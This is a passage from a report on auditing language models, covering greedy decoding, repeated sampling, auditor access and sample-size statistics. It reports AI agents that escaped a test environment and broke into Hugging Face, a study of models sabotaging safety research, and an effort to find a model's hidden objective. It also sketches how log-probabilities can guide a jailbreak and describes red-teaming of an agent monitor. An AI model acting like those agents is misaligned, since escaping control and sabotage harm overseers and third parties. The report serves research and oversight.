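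Newer systems achieve determinism with less slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that controls the shape of the batch instead of rewriting every routine. The system handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant serving. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) fixed only the few values through which the batch influences the choice of routine. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism has to extend beyond the arithmetic to the whole system, including the scheduler that forms the batches and the store of reused computations.

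This progress weakens half of the case against greedy decoding. Variation at temperature 0 now looks like an engineering problem that can be solved with fairly low overhead, at least on the open-weight models in these tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may even want the solution themselves, because exact repeatability also helps with reinforcement learning. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, a training run stayed stable with it and collapsed without it. But even if greedy answers were perfectly repeatable, customers of a locked model still wouldn't get them.

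### What a single greedy answer hides

Suppose a model asked to choose between A and B picks A 52% of the time and B 48% of the time at the provider's default settings. Under greedy decoding, it picks A every time. An auditor who repeats the greedy test 100 times sees 100 As and may conclude that the model firmly prefers A, even though users at the default settings get B nearly half the time.

Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a change. If a model's rate of choosing A falls from 52% to 48% in the next version, the greedy result goes from always A to always B. Customers would hardly notice a shift of four percentage points, but the audit would show a complete reversal.

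In longer replies, the greedy answer may not even be the usual one. Suppose a model starts 40% of its replies to a request with "Sure" and then helps, while it starts 35% with "Sorry" and 25% with "Unfortunately" and then refuses. The model refuses 60% of the time, but its greedy reply helps because "Sure" is the most likely first token.

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked language models to answer psychiatric questionnaires as patients from various demographic groups would. One was the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, with the total sorted into five severity categories. To test the effect of temperature 0, Keough took twelve patient profiles and four models and collected 30 replies for each pairing of profile and model at the provider's default settings and another 30 at temperature 0. The 2,880 replies were numbers, so there was no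 grader to add variation.

Keough's measure is the probability that two replies to the same prompt from the same model fall into different severity categories. Averaged over the four models, it was 31.71% at the default settings and 13.13% at temperature 0. These figures measure disagreement between replies, not error, and they can look large even when most replies fall into the same category. A model that put 80% of its replies in one category and 20% in the next would score 32%.

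| Model | Two replies differ in category, default settings | Two replies differ in category, temperature 0 | Profiles with the same total in all 30 replies, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.32% | 1.55% | 7 of 12 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23.47% | 4.14% | 9 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.64% | 9.06% | 0 of 12 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.42% | 37.76% | 0 of 12 |

The averages describe none of the four models well. GPT-4o-mini went from the second least consistent to almost perfectly consistent, which Keough attributes to "a sampler being silenced" rather than to steadier judgement. GLM-4.7 barely changed, and the small drop could be chance. The service running it may have ignored the temperature setting, or rounding differences may have grown as it reasoned before answering, which none of the other models did. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Keough concludes that users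 can't know whether a service has applied the setting unless they measure it.

Cases near a total of 10, the line between watchful waiting and active treatment, resemble the 52/48 example. In 15 of the 48 combinations of model and profile, between 20% and 80% of the default replies fell on each side of that line. Keough writes that at temperature 0 the replies in these cases all fall on one side, with no sign that the cases were borderline. That may not be true of all 15, since 8 of the 48 combinations still had replies on both sides at temperature 0.

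In the same data, greedy decoding (temperature 0) would usually have given an auditor each model's typical answer. The usual category at temperature 0 matched the usual category at the default settings in 89.6% of the combinations, and the two fell on the same side of the treatment line in 93.8%. But in 35.4% of combinations, the answer at temperature 0 lay outside the middle half of the default replies.

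Keough's default replies also suggest that a distribution can be stable when single replies are not. The collection repeated one from eight months earlier, and the average total for a profile had moved by only 0.23 points, with no profile moving more than 0.50. It was not a strict repeat, because two of the four models had different version names by then. Still, an auditor comparing averages would have found almost the same result, while one comparing single replies would have seen the category change about a third of the time.

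### The argument of *Stochastic CHAOS*

Joshi and colleagues make the broadest case against deterministic testing. They argue that a language model is a probability distribution over replies, and that a greedy test covers one point of it. They distinguish bitwise determinism, distributional reproducibility and semantic stability, which correspond closely to getting the same text, the same rate and the same conclusion. They think the last two should be the goal.

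Their argument about safety is simple. If the greedy reply to a dangerous prompt is harmless, a greedy test records a risk of zero for that prompt, however likely the model is to give a harmful reply when it samples. People can also press the "regenerate" button, and attackers can retry as often as they like. If each reply has a probability q of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply in k attempts is:

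```
P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^k
```

If a prompt has a 1% chance (q) of producing a harmful reply on each attempt, sixteen attempts have a 15% chance of producing at least one. Joshi and colleagues call such prompts "concealed risk" because they pass a greedy test but fail under repeated sampling.

They also claim that the problem gets worse as models become more capable, because a better model's most likely answer is safe while harmful replies remain among its less likely ones. The evidence for this is thin, since the results in the table comparing models on concealed risk, and in a similar table on reasoning, are described as coming from simulations. The formula holds regardless, but how much probability real models give to harmful replies is an empirical question.

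Howard and colleagues offer a partial answer. When the open models they tested had answered a prompt harmlessly under greedy decoding, about 1% of replies at temperature 2.0 were harmful, which they consider a low risk. It is low for someone who asks once, but the example above applies to an attacker who tries sixteen times if the risk is spread evenly over the prompts. If a few prompts account for most of the risk, retrying the others achieves little.

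In their reply to Thinking Machines Lab, Joshi and colleagues also mistakenly treat deterministic inference and greedy decoding as nearly the same thing. Batch-invariant routines make the arithmetic repeatable but don't change how tokens are sampled. A server using them could draw a thousand replies at a temperature of 1.0 with a new seed each time, and the replies would differ but anyone could replay them. This is why the guarantee in *CoRun* covers sampling decisions. The argument is therefore a good one against testing only the greedy answer, but not against restoring the seed. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits.

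### A finding that held under both

The choice of decoding doesn't always matter. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models political questions from American surveys and varied only what the person asking said about themselves. When the person said nothing, all six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans, on 70–77% of questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

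The main experiment used one reply per question at temperature 1.0, so Törnberg and Schimmel checked whether chance could explain this asymmetry. For 500 questions, they collected three more replies at temperature 1.0 and one at temperature 0, and measured how far the models' answers were from those of Democratic respondents on a scale from 0 to 1. On average over four replies at temperature 1.0, the conservative introduction increased the distance by 0.150 and the progressive one left it unchanged. At temperature 0, the conservative introduction increased it by 0.148 and the progressive one reduced it by 0.012. Every model showed the asymmetry at both temperatures. Its size changed most for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.101 to 0.135.

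For at least one model, the temperature-0 run may not have been greedy. Törnberg and Schimmel sent their requests through an intermediary and don't report checking whether the two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, applied the setting. Dai and Fan found that the GPT-5 family rejects the setting. The comparison is more reliable for the other four models, and their results all agree.

The result probably held because there were few near-ties between answers for greedy decoding to hide. In most cases, a model gave the same letter in all four replies at temperature 1.0, so its greedy answer was bound to match. The finding was also a large difference averaged over hundreds of questions, so a few reversed answers would barely change it. Greedy decoding is most likely to mislead when a claim rests on a single prompt or a small difference. For broad comparisons like this one, auditors lose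 very little without temperature 0, since a few ordinary replies per question lead to the same conclusion.

### Rare and severe replies

One objection to reporting statistics is that an average can hide a rare, severe reply. Suppose graders score medical advice for harm from 0 to 10. One model gives slightly careless advice, scored 2, in half of its replies and harmless advice in the rest. Another recommends a fatal dose, scored 10, in one reply in 500 and is otherwise faultless. Their averages are 1.0 and 0.02, so the model that sometimes recommends a fatal dose looks fifty times safer.

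That is a good reason not to average harm scores, but repeated sampling doesn't require averaging. The auditor can treat "recommends a fatal dose" as a separate behaviour, report its 0.2% rate and publish the replies. If 100,000 people a day asked such questions, 200 would get the fatal advice. A greedy test wouldn't help, because it would reveal the fatal dose only if that were the most likely reply.

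The objection is stronger against small samples. An auditor who collected 100 replies from the second model would miss the fatal dose 82% of the time, and detecting rarer behaviours takes even more replies. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that harmful replies appeared at every temperature tested, even at temperature 0, where the rate was about 5.5%, and that three samples or fewer were not enough to rule them out. Larsen estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. So sending each prompt once was already inadequate before providers locked any settings.

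### What a rate cannot replay

Repeated sampling can't reproduce an individual reply. If a model gave each of a reply's 300 tokens a probability of 90%, the chance of getting the same reply again would be about one in 50 trillion.

The older controls were not reliable here either. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, a guide to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, compares replies with and without a seed at the same temperature, 0.7, which OpenAI's own demonstration did not do. GPT-4o wrote the opening of a story about how the universe began three times under each condition. The three openings written without a seed all differed, while two of the three written with a seed of 42 were identical and the other departed from them in its third sentence. Microsoft warns that longer replies generally vary more, even with a seed.

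Three short openings are a tiny sample, but they suggest that the seed had some effect. For some disputes, an unreliable replay is much better than none. Suppose a patient's family produces a transcript in which a model recommended a fatal dose. If an auditor sends the same prompt 1,000 times and gets similar advice in 12 replies, the transcript becomes believable. The family would still need the provider's own records, if the provider kept them, to show what the model wrote that day.

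## The case for privileged access, and the case against it

Providers hold evidence that customers cannot collect by sending prompts. They may have the log of a disputed conversation, the weights of the model that produced it, and the reasoning the model generated before it answered. The third response to locked settings is to show approved auditors some of this evidence without changing the public interface.

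People who favour privileged access accept that repeated sampling can establish a behaviour rate, but they also want information that a rate doesn't provide. Suppose a system gives dangerous advice in one reply out of 1,000. Its model might almost always refuse, or it might comply 10% of the time while a separate filter catches 99% of the harmful replies. The behaviour rate is 0.1% in both cases, but anyone who gets past the filter in the second case receives dangerous advice a hundred times as often.

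### Where the argument comes from

Researchers were asking for better access years before providers removed the sampling settings. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, started from structured access, in which the provider keeps the weights and outsiders use the model through an interface that limits what they can do. To find the least access that each kind of safety research needs, they counted the forms of access used in published papers and interviewed researchers.

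Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get enough access to the most capable models. People who evaluated models had fewer complaints. Most evaluations at the time recorded only behaviour, and many required only sending prompts and reading the replies. The interviewees thought evaluators should go further and try to understand how a model works.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that providers build a "research API" for sufficiently trusted researchers. It would let them see the model's scores for each token, choose and modify the sampling algorithm, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they supply. It would also keep old versions available after new ones came out. OpenAI's ordinary customers could already set the temperature in 2023, so Bucknall and Trager were asking for additional control. On several flagship models of 2026, auditors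 have less control than Bucknall and Trager assumed they would already have.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box auditors send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box auditors also see some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box auditors can examine everything inside the model and fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers material such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. By these definitions, a provider that withdraws log-probabilities moves its auditors from grey-box to black-box access.

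Casper and colleagues give several reasons for distrusting black-box audits. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so auditors pick the ones they think matter and can miss a failure that only an unusual phrase triggers. Auditors also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test prompts can change the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Google argued in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

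*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives black-box access more credit. It treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. It also notes that black-box access carries less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest, since it accepts that some audits may need more access and considers which ones.

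The following year, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted "trust but verify" as its principle for governing advanced AI. In 2026 the argument widened from access to the model to access to the company, because OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also argues that a model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. It wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with the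 access of an employee.

### How far more data can replace access

Auditors who can't get deeper access may be able to compensate with more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) measured this trade-off by training small neural networks, called probes, to perform audits. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and how much of the audited model the probe could see. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answers. Higher levels added the scores or probabilities behind the answers, and then the values computed in the model's internal layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

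The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. The probes examined 1,650 small classifiers, with 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access did. Access was decisive in the second task, which was to detect a developer cheating by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent.

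In the third task, the probes had to distinguish lies from honest replies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer was crucial, but access to additional layers was not. On kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data, more access did not always help, though larger probes still did better.

An auditor who compares how a model scores job applicants with different names may do well to ask for free credits to run more queries before asking for log-probabilities. More queries would be a poor substitute for access if the auditor wanted to know whether the model is lying. The classifiers in the first task took only five numbers as input, so the number of extra queries needed to make up for limited access could be very different for Claude or Gemini. Goyal and colleagues also note that other audit methods might achieve more than their probes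 did with the same resources.

### What a provider could grant

The table runs roughly from the least sensitive grant to the most.

| Grant | Audit question it helps to answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rate limits and free credits | How often does a rare behaviour occur? | No new kind of information, but many more replies to imitate |
| Retained snapshots | Did the weights in use at the time show the behaviour? | Old flaws that newer versions have fixed |
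| Record of sampling settings | Did two audits test the same distribution? | Almost nothing |
| Adjustable sampling | How close is a refusal to failing? | Settings that weaken safety training |
| Log-probabilities | How likely is a particular short answer? | Material for distillation and for guided attacks |
| Full reasoning text | What did the model consider before it answered? | Richer material for distillation |
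| Versions without safeguards | What could the model do if the safeguards failed? | Dangerous help for anyone who obtains the login |
| Weights | Which internal processes produce the behaviour? | The whole model, permanently if someone copies it |

The first three grants cost the provider money but reveal few secrets. An auditor needs about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in 10,000. At five cents a reply, that costs $1,500. If each test is a long agent task costing $5, the total is $150,000, which few university groups could spend on one finding.

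Snapshots matter because providers replace models while people are still arguing about them. Google now routes requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so an auditor who reported a fault in the older model can't demonstrate it by requesting that model by name. The provider would have to keep the filters and hidden instructions as well as the weights, because if either has changed since the finding, the old weights alone won't reproduce the served system.

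There is little reason to reserve the record of sampling settings for approved auditors. Google Cloud already publishes the fixed values for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and other providers could do the same. A dated list of changes would be even more useful, because an auditor who saw a change in how often a behaviour occurs could check whether the temperature had changed too.

Log-probabilities are more dangerous because they can guide an attack. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 100,000 attempts, and changing one word of the prompt raises that to once in 10,000. Someone who sends each version 100 times will almost certainly see only refusals and can't tell that the change helped. With log-probabilities, the attacker sees the log-probability of "Sure" rise from −11.5 to −9.2, keeps the new word and tries another change. Three more improvements of that size would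 bring the probability to one in ten. Auditors can use the same method to find weaknesses before attackers do, and Casper and colleagues list it among the techniques that black-box access rules out.

The reasoning text can help an auditor distinguish cases that look identical from outside. A model may refuse to help with a fraud because it identifies the request as harmful or because it identifies it as a test. Only the first reason would make an auditor confident that the model will refuse a real criminal. The text is imperfect evidence because it can omit what determined the answer.

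Some outside evaluators already get a model's raw chain of thought, which is its unedited reasoning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, received it for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of the model. Evaluators can use a version without filters to distinguish a model that almost always refuses from one that complies 10% of the time but has a filter that hides this.

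An auditor who has a model's weights regains every control that the providers have withdrawn, and can also fine-tune the model to look for abilities it doesn't normally show and study its internal activity. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, but a team with only API access did not.

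Auditors can have most of these benefits without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the provider's computers but can't take the weights away. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), no outside evaluators had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The paper sets out three levels of access, places white-box access in the third, and describes the second as "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

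### Theft and misuse

Every auditor with deep access is another place from which a model or a secret can leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from that year. Attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed the organisation's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The harm from a stolen public-model key is mostly financial, but a criminal who stole a key to a model without safeguards could get the help that safeguards exist to prevent.

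Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections: interfaces that never release the parameters, secure rooms on the company's premises, and contracts like those auditors sign in other industries. METR's post on confidentiality describes further precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, so that most of its own staff don't see the most sensitive material.

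These measures protect well against the theft of weights, which are large files that a company can keep on its own machines. They protect knowledge less well, because an evaluator who has learned how a company trains its next model can't forget it, and a contract only allows a penalty after the evaluator has disclosed it.

A provider can limit misuse by recording everything the auditor does and withdrawing access if something looks wrong. But the provider can then see which prompts the auditor is using. It could correct the model's answers to those prompts and little else, which is one of the problems that deeper access was supposed to solve. An auditor can reduce this risk by holding back some prompts and sending them later from an ordinary account.

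### Testing a system the public does not use

A model with adjustable sampling and no filters is a different system from the one customers use. If an auditor reports that it gave dangerous advice in 10% of replies, readers may take that as the risk to the public, even if the public rate is 0.1%. Supporters of repeated sampling make the same objection to greedy decoding, and the objection is justified whenever an auditor uses privileged access to estimate what customers experience.

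The solution is to use both kinds of access for different claims. The auditor can measure the behaviour rate through an ordinary paid account, then use the special version to find out where the behaviour comes from. Running the same prompts on both at the provider's default settings would show how much the two systems differ. The ordinary account also offers some protection against a provider that gives its known auditors a better-behaved system than it gives everyone else, although proving what a provider served is a harder problem.

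Apollo's argument suggests another reply, that unreleased systems are also worth auditing. No customer was using the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so an auditor restricted to released products could not have tested them before the break-in.

### Dependence on the audited company

The most serious objection is that the company decides who gets access, what they see and whether they can come back. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of them because of their social ties to AI companies. The essay quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong ties of this kind.

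The terms of recent investigations show how providers can control the work of outside auditors. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

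METR had asked for much more in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Anthropic offers better terms, but they still have limits. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto METR's published conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and reveal whether they depended on redacted material.

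A report that says what it has redacted is more candid than one that doesn't, but readers still can't follow the steps from the evidence to the conclusion, and a second auditor can't repeat them without the same access. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. By contrast, anyone with an account can check a finding based on repeated sampling by paying for the replies.

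Financial ties also create dependence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announces that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The announcement acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report it.

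METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive without help from AI companies. But METR states on its website that it uses access and tokens they provide, and donations can't buy access to an unreleased model. An evaluator that wants access to a company's next model has a reason to be careful about how it criticises the current one, even if nobody at the company makes a threat.

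Evaluators would depend less on the companies if the law gave them a right of access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more broadly whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is leading the race it proposes to slow. A legal right of access would answer much of this criticism if the government enforcing it were independent of the companies.

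### Researchers without a contract

Companies can admit only a few evaluators, and they choose which. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that third-party access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to a black-box API. It also notes that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. A researcher who studies political bias or medical advice on a small grant is unlikely to be invited to work inside Anthropic, and may care about harms that the approved evaluators aren't looking for.

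Privileged access could even leave such researchers worse off. A provider that can point to its approved auditors may feel less pressure to give everyone else usable tools. The best safeguard is to keep the low-risk grants out of the privileged tier. Providers could publish their sampling settings and any changes to them, and offer credits to any researcher with a reasonable proposal. They would then need to vet people only for access to things like unfiltered models and internal data.

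Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. The two groups can also check each other. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

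Researchers without a contract also need legal protection. An auditor who sends the same harmful request thousands of times looks much like an attacker, and the provider's abuse-detection systems may suspend the account halfway through the study. If the terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, the auditor can also face the threat of a lawsuit. Locked settings increase these risks because they force auditors to send more requests.

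The usual remedy is a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. The rules might require researchers to leave other users' data alone and to report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. Many software companies make similar promises to people who look for security holes. A safe harbour would let an independent auditor use ordinary customer access without risking the account, though it gives no one extra access. It is hard to tell researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers, so a provider might ask people to register before a large study. Registration would reveal who the auditors are and so weaken the check that an anonymous account provides.

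### What exists in December 2026

The US government's AI testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the centre changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under agreements announced in August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI give the centre access to major new models before and after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the centre's pre-release tests as an example of deeper access. NIST's short summaries of the centre's work don't mention sampling settings.

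One of those summaries records an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying private data and models without copying them. Such software could make it safer to give auditors some of the more sensitive kinds of access.

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the text. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the framework covers sampling. The centre's independence is also in question, because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

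The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. One of the four models was a pre-release snapshot of Claude. A snapshot has fixed weights, but the term doesn't specify which sampling settings the institute could control.

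This access depends on politics as well as on the companies. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. By October 12 the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

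Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

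Evaluators have used such access to find faults that customers couldn't have looked for. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

METR lists what OpenAI provided for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation: model versions, raw reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. Sampling settings aren't on the list. Anthropic's account of embedded evaluation with Accenture describes watching models during training, following decisions and speaking to employees. It doesn't mention sampling either, though someone with an employee's tools could probably change the settings or find out what they are.

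The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model when the provider's documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and it can appoint independent experts to do so. The Act lets it request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't mention sampling settings, but this wording seems broad enough to cover them.

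The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For models that may pose systemic risks, its safety chapter commits companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning text of both where it exists. This commitment does not list sampling settings, and it has exceptions, including for models that are similarly safe to one already assessed.

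The same chapter contains a limited safe harbour. Companies agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as those on user data and responsible disclosure. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' prompts and replies without permission. The protection covers evaluators the company has given access to, so it does little for a researcher with an ordinary account.

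California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the state's narrow definition did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that US law require developers of the most advanced models to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further and outlines legislation based on five principles, which cover embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development. Amodei presents Anthropic's work with METR as a voluntary first step and says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with AI companies, encourages similar steps across the industry. The outline doesn't mention sampling settings. A law based on it could give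 approved evaluators a right of access that no company could withdraw, but an auditor using an ordinary account would still need the provider to publish its settings.

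## How many samples a finding needs

Auditors can replace greedy decoding with repeated sampling only if they can collect enough replies, and how many they need depends on the claim. A few hundred replies will measure a common behaviour to within five percentage points, but ruling out a rare one can take tens of thousands. The simplest case is independent replies to a single prompt. Qiu (2026) found in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* that replies spread over related prompts can each carry less information.

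### Margins of error

Suppose a system shows a behaviour with probability p. In n independent replies, the share that show it will differ somewhat from p, and the typical size of the difference is the standard error:

```
standard error = sqrt( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

In about 95% of audits, the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. That distance is the margin of error, m. Rearranging the formula gives the number of replies needed for a chosen margin:

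```
n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²
```

At a rate of 50%, a margin of 5 points takes 385 replies and a margin of 1 point takes 9,604, so five times the precision takes 25 times as many replies. Because p × (1 − p) is largest at 50%, an auditor who has no idea what the rate will be can plan for 50%, and any other rate will need fewer replies. At a rate of 5%, for example, a margin of 1 point takes 1,825.

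A fixed margin of error is of little use for rare behaviours, because a margin of 1 point around a rate of 0.5% covers everything from zero to three times the rate. For these behaviours, precision relative to the rate depends on how many times the behaviour occurs in the sample. With 100 occurrences, the margin is about a fifth of the rate, whether the rate is 1% or 0.01%. But collecting 100 occurrences takes about 10,000 replies at a rate of 1% and about a million at 0.01%.

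### Why the usual interval fails on small tests

After the audit, the auditor still doesn't know p. The usual method is to put the observed share into the standard error formula and report that share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested how well confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) work on small samples. The paper simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using true success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test's own results, were also too narrow.

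The problem is worse in safety audits, where rates are often close to zero. If the true rate is 1% and the auditor collects 100 replies, there is a 37% chance that none shows the behaviour. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. An interval that should miss the true rate 5% of the time misses it at least 37% of the time. A larger test doesn't automatically help, because with 10,000 replies and a true rate of 0.01%, the chance that none shows the behaviour is again 37%.

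Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works for tests with thousands of questions, but they decline to give a minimum safe size. They recommend replacing it everywhere because the better methods are about as easy to run.

One of those methods is the Wilson interval. It considers every possible true rate and keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, calculating the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. With q for the observed share and z for 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

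```
[ q + z²/(2n) ± z × sqrt( q × (1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

Suppose 12 of 200 replies show the behaviour, an observed rate of 6%. The Wilson interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%, while the usual method gives 2.7% to 9.3%. The Wilson interval extends further above 6% than below it because the standard error grows with the true rate being considered, from 1.3 points at 3.5% to 2.1 points at 10.2%. If only one of the 200 replies shows the behaviour, the usual interval starts below zero, at −0.5%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 2.8%.

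Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely and updates it with the test results. For 12 occurrences in 200 replies, it nearly matches the Wilson interval. They prefer both to the "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval, which is wider than it needs to be and would have a lower end of 3.1% here.

### When the behaviour never appears

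If n replies are all clean, the auditor can't conclude that the rate is zero, but can rule out rates at which a clean run would be very unlikely. The chance of n clean replies is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996
p ≈ 3 / n          because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

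By the *rule of three*, 300 replies without the behavior being tested for rule out rates above about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 such replies.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that used language models to translate written descriptions into a formal engineering language and corrected the output until it followed the language's rules. All 604 test cases succeeded, and an exact calculation put the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same answer, 3/604. The paper notes that this limit applies only to cases like those tested. Similarly, 29,956 clean replies to polite requests would not establish a failure rate for hostile ones.

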